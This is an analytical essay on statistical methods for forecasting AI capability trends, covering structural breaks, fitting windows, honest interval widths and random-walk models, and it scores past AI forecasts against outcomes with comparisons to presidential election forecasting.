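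A break in the loss also doesn't imply a break in capability. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who used pre-2024 data to predict capability from loss would have missed nearly all of that gain.

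In 2026 the loss broke from its trend while the ECI did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### How much old data to keep

After a suspected break, a forecaster has to decide how far back the fit should go. Old data pull the estimated slope towards its former value, while discarding them leaves fewer points over a shorter period. For *n* evenly spaced points over a period *P*, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is about

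σ√12/(*P*√*n*)

Halving the period doubles the standard error, and halving the number of points multiplies it by √2. Doing both makes it about 2.8 times as large.

The bias can also be calculated. Suppose the slope changes, without a jump in the trend, after a fraction *f* of the window. The slope of a single line fitted to all the data is then a weighted average of the old and new slopes, with a weight of (1 − *f*)²(1 + 2*f*) on the new slope and the rest on the old one. The table uses the ECI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year.

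| Share of the window before the break | Slope from all the data | Standard error after dropping old data, relative to keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.8 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 7.3 | 8 times |

Whether to drop the data from before a break depends on how large the break is compared with the noise. With 12 models over three years and a break halfway, keeping all the data makes the slope 4 points a year too low. Dropping the first half gives a smaller expected squared error if the noise in each score is below about 4.5 points. The ECI's reasoning models scatter around their line by little more than one point, so dropping the old data is clearly better. If the slope had risen only from 6 to 7 points a year, the limit would be about 0.6 points, and keeping the old data would be better despite the bias.

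This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the break is real and when it happened. If they don't, the window is another choice they can make to suit the result. METR's long-run doubling time implies 48-fold growth in three years, while its doubling time for models released since 2023 implies about 330-fold. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports from METR's November update would imply about 1,000-fold. Forecasters can make the choice less arbitrary by fixing a rule for the window in advance, giving older points less weight instead of dropping them, or publishing forecasts from several windows.

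### Finding a break by searching for one

The standard check for a break at a known date is the Chow test. The forecaster fits one line to all the data and then separate lines before and after the date. If *S* is the sum of squared residuals for the single line, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums for the separate lines, and each line has *k* coefficients, the test statistic is

*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*k*)]

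Two lines always fit at least as well as one. A large *F* means the improvement in fit is bigger than extra coefficients would usually produce by chance.

The usual threshold for *F* is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Trying many dates, like trying many formulas, raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. Statisticians correct for this by comparing the largest *F* over all dates with a higher threshold. In a standard large-sample case, with one coefficient that may change and a search over the middle 70% of the data, the threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. This figure does not carry over directly to a trend fitted to a dozen AI models, because trends in time need their own thresholds and the sample is small.

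For its bending line, Epoch AI used a different safeguard, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each estimated quantity. A bend adds two quantities, its date and a new slope. With 13 points, the BIC favors adding the bend if it lowers the sum of squared residuals by about a third or more. Two predictors made of random numbers would lower that sum by 18% on average, and searching for the best bend date can lower it further. The BIC therefore gives limited protection in a series as short as OpenAI's loss record. The search alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change in slope, but it makes both the date and the ratio of the slopes less certain than they look.

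AI trends probably have correlated errors, which can also create false breaks because the data may stay above or below a steady trend for several releases in a row. The Chow test assumes independent errors, so it would too often flag such a run as a change of slope.

A break is most convincing when its date comes from outside the series and later data confirm the new slope. The arrival of reasoning models provides such a date for the ECI. A line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to December 2025 predicts the four records from February to June 2026 to within three points. The old non-reasoning line, extended to June, is about 19 points too low. The test is slightly generous because Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores as new results come in, but those revisions are much smaller than 19 points.

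## How AI trend forecasts have fared and where elections differ

That test used records that were already public. Epoch AI's backtests did too, so the analysts knew how each series continued when they chose which curves to compare. A forecast made in advance is a stricter test because the forecaster can't change the starting date or the curve afterward to fit the result. Only a few such forecasts about AI can be scored, and most cover the same two years.

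### The seven-month trend after March 2025

When METR announced its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, held the record for the longest time horizon. METR estimates this model's time horizon at 60 minutes on its revised task suite. The table doubles that figure every seven months and compares the results with METR's estimates for later models.

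| Model | Released | Seven-month trend | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 min | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 min | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 min | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 185 min | 719 min (318 to 3,960) |

The trend was too low every time, and by February 2026 it was too low by a factor of nearly four. The best model was then about 14 months ahead of a forecast less than a year old. The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on METR's analysis choices, but even the lowest alternative estimate, 5 hours 9 minutes, is well above the three hours the trend implied.

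In each row the trend also falls below METR's interval, partly because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. On the original suite, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes, the trend gives 95 minutes for GPT-5 and 136 for Opus 4.5. METR estimated 138 and 289, with intervals that included the trend's values. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, which used the original figures, found that four models from 2025 reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. A forecaster could reasonably have called that noise, but by November 2026 the gap was too large for that. The seven-month trend gave eight hours, while Faisal reported that the strongest models were finishing tasks of about a work week.

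Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, when GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. METR's first estimate above eight hours came six months later, with Opus 4.6. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Growth was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without a large jump.

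### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was nearly five hours. She later explained that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had raised this figure because growth might have sped up.

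METR's revised figures, published two weeks after the forecast, show how much depended on the choice of trend. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives a time horizon of about 22 hours using the doubling time since 2019, about 45 hours using the one since 2023, and about 124 hours using the 89-day doubling time since 2024. Cotra's range included the 22-hour result but neither of the higher ones.

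On 20 February, five weeks after the forecast, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. On 3 March it corrected its estimate of the model's time horizon to about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median. Two days later Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest tasks at least some of the time. AI agents elsewhere had also written a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

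If the work week that Faisal reports means 40 hours, the best models had reached the top of Cotra's January range weeks before the year ended. Her median was therefore too low, but her revised figure may be too high, because growing from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Ray Fair overcorrected in a similar way after the 1992 election, though Cotra had more evidence for her revision than one surprising result. METR's November tasks also differ from the ones she had in mind, so the results don't cleanly test either forecast. Even a well-calibrated range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss two times in five.

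### Forecasts of benchmark scores

A more formal forecast dates from February 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They used models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers and pick the better one. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models over time, then an S-curve relating ratings to benchmark scores:

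rating = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*)

This requires estimating four quantities. The second step can use every model with a score, so it has more data than a fit to only the record-setting models.

The method's forecast for the best agents was 87% in January 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the actual best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. A six-point miss is respectable, since the method's typical error was 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on other benchmarks with 38 older models. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

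Pimpale and colleagues had results for only eight models on RE-Bench's AI research tasks, so their 95% interval for when AI would match experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that such small samples imply large uncertainty, and that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for the new reasoning models. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the forecast for the best agents was too optimistic.

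Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this benchmark. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 predicted 88% by the end of the year.

Forecasts were far too low on mathematics and harder programming problems. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports predicting that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

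Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, was much too low, even though it was well above the average for experts, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the public.

| Forecast | Central value | Stated interval | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025: 50% horizon, extended to February 2026 | 3.1 hours | – | 12 hours | Too low |
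| Cotra, January 2026: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (60%) | About 40 hours by November | Too low so far |
| Cotra, March 2026: the same | Over 100 hours | – | About 40 hours by November | Possibly too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025: SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | – | 81% at end of 2025 | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | – | 74.5% | Too high |
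| Survey respondents: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | – | 81% | Too high |
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Outcome outside it | 94% by September | Too low |
| Todd, August 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | Outcome outside it | 53% at end of 2025 | Too low |
| Most of the LEAP panel: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | – | Passed in April 2026 | Too low |

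### Do forecasters mostly underestimate AI?

Most of the errors in the table are underestimates, including the largest ones. Odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, give a fair way to compare scores near 100% with lower ones. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of the odds on SWE-bench Verified was 1.6 times too high, while Todd's forecast of the odds on FrontierMath was about 33 times too low.

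Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which developers can't raise by training models to score well on a test. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated progress at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% adds only two points, but it is a doubling, so it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

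Many forecasters faced the same uncertainty about the 2024 acceleration, so their errors are not independent. Similarly, all eight election forecasts in 2000 overestimated Gore's vote, but these errors count as far fewer than eight separate failures. The three overestimates in the AI table also share a cause, because they all concern SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The table's nine rows may contain only two or three independent tests.

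Any review done before a forecast's deadline will also find too many underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level but can't prove too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it could not yet appear as a miss in the table.

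*AI 2027* as a whole predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The 80% time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the faulty curve, so a strict scorer would count the time-horizon forecast as too high.

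### Why AI growth is easier to predict than a vote

A time horizon has to double between 15 and 16 times to grow from GPT-2's three seconds to a work week. Errors in single horizons are small by comparison, so time horizons have clearly grown enormously. By contrast, the president's party has received between 46.3% and 52.0% of the two-party vote in every presidential election since 2000. Even a good fundamentals model is typically off by about two points, which is large compared with the differences it has to predict.

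In 2000, a naive guess of 50% would have beaten all eight election forecasts. The naive guess for AI is no further progress, which would have left the time horizon at one hour in February 2026. METR's seven-month trend predicted 1.6 doublings by then, and 3.6 took place. The forecast missed more than half of the doublings, but unlike the election forecasts, it was far better than the naive guess.

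AI forecasters also learn about their mistakes within months, while election forecasters wait four years. Cotra had new evidence within five weeks and revised her forecast in less than two months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had shortened their median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had continued the faster trend. Successive AI models can quickly reveal a wrong growth rate, although they are not independent tests.

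### What elections have that AI trends lack

A two-party vote share means the same thing in 1948 and 2024, but METR can revise a model's time horizon after a forecaster has used it. In January 2026, METR's new tasks more than halved the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4. In March, METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons when it corrected its curve fitting. A forecast's accuracy can therefore depend on which version of the estimate the scorer uses.

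Benchmarks can also stop measuring progress reliably before a forecast's deadline. Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from nearly unsolved to nearly complete in 14 months, so it can no longer distinguish fast progress from very fast progress. From May until the November update, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Almost all of Cotra's forecast range of 15 to 40 hours lay above that limit, so nobody could have scored her forecast properly on the old tasks.

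Developers also try to improve the scores that forecasters are predicting. Candidates try to influence elections too, but the vote is what an election forecaster wants to predict, while a higher benchmark score is useful evidence only if the improvement carries over to other work. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answers. In METR's November tests, AI models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that calls for judgment.

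Election forecasters also use past vote shares to predict future vote shares, while many AI forecasters use time horizons to predict something that has never happened, such as AI taking over all AI research. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate this research. Because past data don't include full automation, forecasters have to guess what time horizon it would require.

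Even the forecasters behind *AI 2027* find this difficult for the narrower goal of automating coding. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. After Opus 4.6 appeared, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one year. With his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

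### The case for trusting the trend

Advocates of extrapolation mainly cite its record. In its post, FAI attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness" and gives the paper that predicted an early plateau as its example. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits the best AI forecasters with taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction.

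Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo. It described chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and it estimated that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nardo judges that the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not. The scenario is better evidence for forecasting several years ahead than anything in the table, because most of these systems didn't exist when Kokotajlo described them. But it is only one scenario, and it became well known partly because it did well. Election models with good records also get attention partly for that reason.

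METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, for models released from 2019 to March 2025. This supports METR's choice of an exponential curve for the period as a whole, but it can't show that the growth rate will stay the same.

Some advocates also extrapolate from the recent acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. AI that fully drives its own improvement could be less than a year away, according to what Mowshowitz calls a naive extrapolation. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. This makes the extrapolation more plausible, but it still assumes that a feedback loop observed for about a year will keep growing.

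Cotra also uses trends to judge what won't happen soon. In the March post on Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%. She added that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that could show it wouldn't happen soon. Judging that a milestone is far off requires less precision than forecasting its date. Even a rough growth rate can show that a milestone is ten doublings away, but it is much less useful when the milestone may be only one or two away.

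### The case against

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, argues that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

The essay's stronger argument is that benchmark scores may overstate what AI can do on other tasks because of which tasks benchmarks include. METR's original tasks all had precise instructions and answers that software could check, and developers can train AI on just this sort of task. The essay compares forecasting transformative AI from such tasks to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the moon landing.

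In the comments, one reader defended the trend as an empirical regularity, like a scaling law, that doesn't need a theory to be useful. The reader also suggested that the bias may affect the level of a time horizon more than its growth, because METR had found similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks. Another pointed out that even METR's messier tasks aren't very messy. The first reader's defense is fair for forecasts of time horizons but weaker for forecasts of automated research, which depend on the level as well as the growth rate.

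AI's recent results in mathematics support both sides. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which its AI agents had found. So progress on exercises with known answers carried over to unsolved problems. But the essay had already named some famous open problems as exceptions to its argument, because it's clear in advance what would count as a solution.

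*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

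The gap in level is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of ordinary work. METR also warns against this, since its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But the 26.7 hours is a conversion from another index, not a METR measurement, and the conversion adds error. Horizons can also differ greatly in level and still grow at similar rates, as METR found for visual computer use.

Slower growth inside the companies would be more damaging to the forecasts, but four months of data from one company can't establish a different long-run rate. Naam also responds to the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. This could matter a great deal at the 80% level, because if a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could complete 80% of the tasks at any length.

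Nardo praises the record of extrapolation but doubts that it will remain as useful, because politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and the same forecasters have done worse at predicting those. For example, forecasters can't tell from past training compute whether a government will restrict the next training run.

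## How wide an honest interval should be

An honest 95% interval should contain about 95% of outcomes over many forecasts, so it can be too wide as well as too narrow. Its width depends on which sources of error the forecaster includes, and several of these are large when there are few data points. The forecaster can calculate much of the uncertainty in a trend forecast but can only state a guess for the rest, such as the chance that a government will restrict the next training run.

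### Scatter and an uncertain line

Suppose eight AI models set records at evenly spaced dates over two years, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of their time horizons. The residual scatter is 0.5 doublings, so a model's horizon typically differs from the line by a factor of about 1.4. The forecaster uses the line to predict the horizon of a model released two years after the last of the eight.

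If the forecaster knew the line exactly, only the scatter would matter. About 95% of new models would fall within 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 doublings of the line, a factor of about 2 either way.

But the forecaster has estimated the line from eight points. The standard error of a forecast for time *t* is

*s*√(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − mean *t*)²/*S*),

where *s* is the residual scatter, *n* is the number of models, mean *t* is their average release date and *S* is the sum of the squared deviations of the release dates from that average. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new model itself. The 1/*n* is the uncertainty about the height of the line at the middle of the data. The last term is the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the forecast lies from the middle.

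Here the average date is one year after the first model, the forecast date is four years after it, and *S* is 3.43. The three terms are 1, 0.125 and 2.625, so uncertainty in the slope accounts for 70% of the forecast variance. The standard error is 0.97 doublings, almost twice the scatter, and the 95% interval widens to a factor of 3.7 in either direction.

The scatter is also an estimate. Fitting two quantities to eight points leaves six degrees of freedom, so the estimated scatter can easily be too small by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.447. The interval is then 2.37 doublings either way, a factor of about 5. For a central forecast of a 40-hour horizon, it runs from about 8 hours to about 200.

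With sixteen models in the same two years, the factor would be 3.3. But the formula assumes independent errors, and successive AI models have an effective sample size smaller than their number, so doubling the releases would help less than the formula implies.

### Specification, measurement and regime change

The regression formula assumes that the specification is correct. METR's doubling time since 2019 implies 3.7 doublings over two years, while its doubling time since 2023 implies 5.6, and this gap is not visible in the scatter around either fit. If the forecaster gives equal weight to a fit that predicts four doublings and one that predicts six, each with the standard error calculated above, the central forecast becomes five doublings and the interval becomes a factor of 7.6 either way.

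The scatter already includes part of the measurement error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the limited set of about 230 tasks as a source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in both directions. That corresponds to a standard error of about 0.5 doublings, the same size as the scatter in the example. Errors that differ from model to model show up as scatter, so adding them again would count them twice, but errors common to all the models don't show up there.

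Such errors matter when the measure changes before the forecast's date. Costa estimates that five doublings on METR's original tasks would have been about six on the revised ones. The statistical method can also change the measured horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, some horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also see no reason to expect longer future tasks to follow the roughly linear relation seen in current ones. If shared errors could change the new measurement by a factor of 2, the interval grows to a factor of 9.

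METR's record shows why the interval should allow for changes in the growth rate. Eleven models over six years, with the same scatter as in the example, would give an interval of a factor of 2.6 for a forecast one year ahead. The trend METR published in March 2025 was too low by a factor of nearly 4 within a year, because growth had sped up in a way that could not be predicted from the scatter around the old line.

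A forecaster can include this risk as an explicit probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the growth rate doubles halfway through the two years, and a 10% chance that growth stops at that point. Either change moves the result by 2.5 doublings, and the interval becomes a factor of 16 in each direction.

| Sources of error included | 95% interval, factor either way |
|---|---|
| Scatter around a known line | 2.0 |
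| Plus uncertain height and slope | 3.7 |
| Plus uncertain scatter (t multiplier) | 5.2 |
| Plus two rival specifications | 7.6 |
| Plus shared measurement error | 9 |
| Plus a 20% chance of regime change | 16 |

The first three rows follow from the data. The others depend on judgment, and the probability of a regime change is the hardest to defend. METR's series has had one clear speed-up in about seven years. That rate implies a 25% chance of another in the next two years, but a single event is consistent with anything from under 1% to about 80%. Election forecasters had the same difficulty in 2020. According to Sabato's Crystal Ball, The Economist widened the uncertainty in its model during the campaign, which moved the win probabilities by about three points. Nate Silver said the pandemic was forcing "a lot of ad-hoc decisions". An ad hoc probability is still better than implicitly assuming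 zero, provided readers can see it and change it.

Published AI forecasts often go no further than the top rows of the table. For example, the time-horizon forecast for October 2028 by Ho and colleagues has an upper end of 30 weeks, only 1.8 times their central figure, or about four months of progress at the five-month doubling time they derive. If the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November 2026 update continued, a horizon of one work week in November 2026 would grow to more than 80 weeks by October 2028. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and warn that it ignores what drives the trend, but their interval doesn't account for this.

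### When shocks last

Developers build each model on the last, so an unusual gain may carry over to all later models. Regression, however, assumes that one model's distance from the trend line doesn't help predict the next model's distance.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models technologies in this second way, as a random walk with drift. At each step, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of variance *K*². Each step starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate.

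To forecast *T* steps ahead from *m* past steps, one takes the latest value and adds *T* times the average past step. The *T* future shocks contribute a variance of *K*²*T*. The average step is itself uncertain, with variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the step by *T* multiplies that variance by *T*². The variance of the forecast error is therefore

*K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*).

The first term remains even with unlimited data. In the regression formula, by contrast, if the line were known exactly, only the constant scatter would remain, no matter how far ahead the forecast goes.

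There are seven steps between the eight models, and two more years at the same pace add another seven. If *K* is 0.5 doublings, the variance is 0.25 × (7 + 7) = 3.5 and the standard error is 1.87 doublings. With the same multiplier of 2.447, the interval extends 4.6 doublings either way, which is a factor of about 24 instead of 5.

Eight points are too few to show which description is right. A random walk with steps this noisy has an average scatter of only about 0.4 doublings around the best straight line, so its points would look slightly closer to the line than those in the regression example.

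Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, kitchen ranges, transistors, solar modules and DNA sequencing, using hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date. For each technology, they estimated the average step and *K* from five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

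The errors grew with the forecast period roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Positive correlation between shocks can explain this, since a year of unusually fast progress would tend to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for the correlation, with the same value for every technology, because the individual series were too short to estimate their own. A value of 0.63 matched the size of the errors well across the 20 forecast periods. They chose the value to match those errors, so this isn't an independent test, but one value might not have fit all 20 periods. In the AI example, their approximate formula for correlated shocks raises the factor from 24 to about 60.

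Several of the 53 series contain a break in trend. The model has no term for these breaks, but the measured errors include their effects, so a forecaster who sets the interval's width from hindcasts like these shouldn't add a full allowance for breaks as well. The errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, so older data were usually worth keeping, at least for these technologies.

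The result may not carry over to AI. The series measure costs and prices, not capabilities. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies those would be. Finally, AI time horizons have grown much faster than anything in the sample improved. The fastest improver, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months.

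Faster technologies in the sample also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted two formulas to this relation, and for a doubling time of 131 days they give a *K* of 1.2 or 2.1 doublings a year. The example's 0.5 doublings per step is about 0.9 a year, so it isn't especially pessimistic. But using those formulas for AI means extrapolating to more than twice the fastest rate in their data, which is itself a reason for a wide interval.

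### From levels to dates

Many AI forecasts give the date when a trend will reach some threshold. An interval in doublings can be roughly converted to time by multiplying it by the doubling time. The regression interval of 2.37 doublings is about 14 months either way if the horizon doubles every six months, but about 8.5 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. Fast growth can therefore make a date look precise even when the level is very uncertain.

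A more careful way to convert the interval into dates is to find when each edge crosses the threshold. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months and the threshold is four doublings above the end of the fitted line, so the central date is two years away. The upper edge of the regression interval crosses the threshold after about 13 months, and the lower edge after about three years and eight months. The range extends 11 months before the central date and 20 months after it because the interval widens over time.

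With the random walk, the same calculation gives a range from about 10 months to more than 14 years. The late end is so distant because seven noisy steps leave the growth rate very uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.3 months to 2.6 years. A 99% interval for the date would have no late end, because it would include flat or falling trends. A forecast like this should state the chance that AI passes the threshold by particular dates, including the chance that it hasn't done so by the last one. An average date would hide the long tail, and other curve shapes can make that tail longer.

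### Seven points either way

Lauderdale and Linzer did this exercise in full for election forecasting in 2015. They argued that most fundamentals forecasts overstate how much the economy and past politics can reveal about the next election, because the forecasts leave out uncertainty in the coefficient estimates, in the choice of specification, and in the translation of the popular vote into an Electoral College result.

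They built a Bayesian model of presidential results in each state that accounts for all three and allows both national and state-level predictors, and applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. For predictors about as informative as the usual ones, they found that 95% intervals should extend about 7 points either side of the forecast for the national vote share, and about 10 points either side for a state.

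An interval of seven points either way corresponds to a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the version of Abramowitz's formula fitted to fifteen elections. A candidate forecast to get 52% of the two-party vote has about an 81% chance of winning it if the standard error is 2.3 points, but about 71% if it is 3.6.

The wider interval would have contained six of the eight forecast errors for Al Gore in 2000 and James Campbell's 6.2-point error in 2008, but not Ray Fair's 9-point error in 1992. Those elections do not independently test the interval, because they were in Lauderdale and Linzer's data. In 2020, the interval would have contained Tien and Lewis-Beck's 4.4-point error but neither of Oxford Economics' two forecast errors.

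An interval of 43% to 57% around an even forecast contains every result since 2000. That width accurately reflects how little we can learn about a close election from the economy, though it may make the model seem pointless. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2015), who studied 18 political economy models in nine countries, similarly argue that regression models are not conservative enough, because their assumptions often don't hold in practical forecasting.

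### What averaging, priors and coverage checks can supply

Model averaging includes the disagreement between specifications in the interval, as in the fourth row of the table. It requires a weight for each specification, and a short record gives little basis for choosing those weights. The four trend shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit about equally well, so weights based on fit would stay close to the forecaster's initial weights.

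Averaging also can't remove an error that the specifications share. Moore's law, in its general form, relates a technology's cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. An average of the two is therefore usually wrong by nearly as much as either, and their agreement makes the forecast look more reliable than it is.

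An informative prior adds evidence from outside the series. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) combines a forecast based on economic and political conditions with one based on state and national polls. An AI forecaster could similarly combine a short time-horizon record with a longer record of compute.

Suppose outside evidence suggests that time horizons grow by 2 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.5, while the estimate from the eight models is 3. Bayesian averaging weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error. The regression's standard error is 0.27, so the data get 77% of the weight and the combined estimate is 2.8 doublings a year. The random walk's standard error is 0.66, so the data get only 36% and the combined estimate is 2.4. The prior, here the outside evidence, therefore has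 the most influence when the data are least informative. If that evidence comes from technologies that don't resemble AI, it moves the forecast in the wrong direction and makes the interval narrower. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood similarly warn that methods that forecast other elections well don't necessarily forecast presidential elections well.

Coverage checks, the most direct test of an interval, compare the intervals with outcomes the forecaster held back. Silver's audit of election forecasts shows what such checks can reveal, and Costa asks AI forecasters to fix the rules for them in advance. These checks are again limited by the small number of independent outcomes. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that a one-in-twenty event should happen once in 80 years of presidential elections, so ten past elections can't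 check a 95% interval. Even if ten independent events each had a forecast probability of 70%, anywhere from five to nine of them could plausibly happen.

A perfect record is also weak evidence. If a forecaster's "95%" intervals contained only 80% of outcomes, they would still have about an 11% chance of containing ten in a row. It takes 14 successes without a miss to bring that chance below 5%, which would take 56 years for presidential elections. AI forecasters can collect outcomes faster, though 14 releases aren't 14 independent tests. Intervals of 50% are easier to check because about half of outcomes should fall outside them, but they provide little evidence about the tails, and the width of a 95% interval depends on assumptions about those.

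Judging intervals by coverage alone would also reward one that runs from zero to infinity. A score where lower is better can prevent this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses. For 95% intervals, the standard penalty is 40 times the outcome's distance outside the interval. Widening an interval then improves the expected score only if it reduces the expected penalty by more than the added width.

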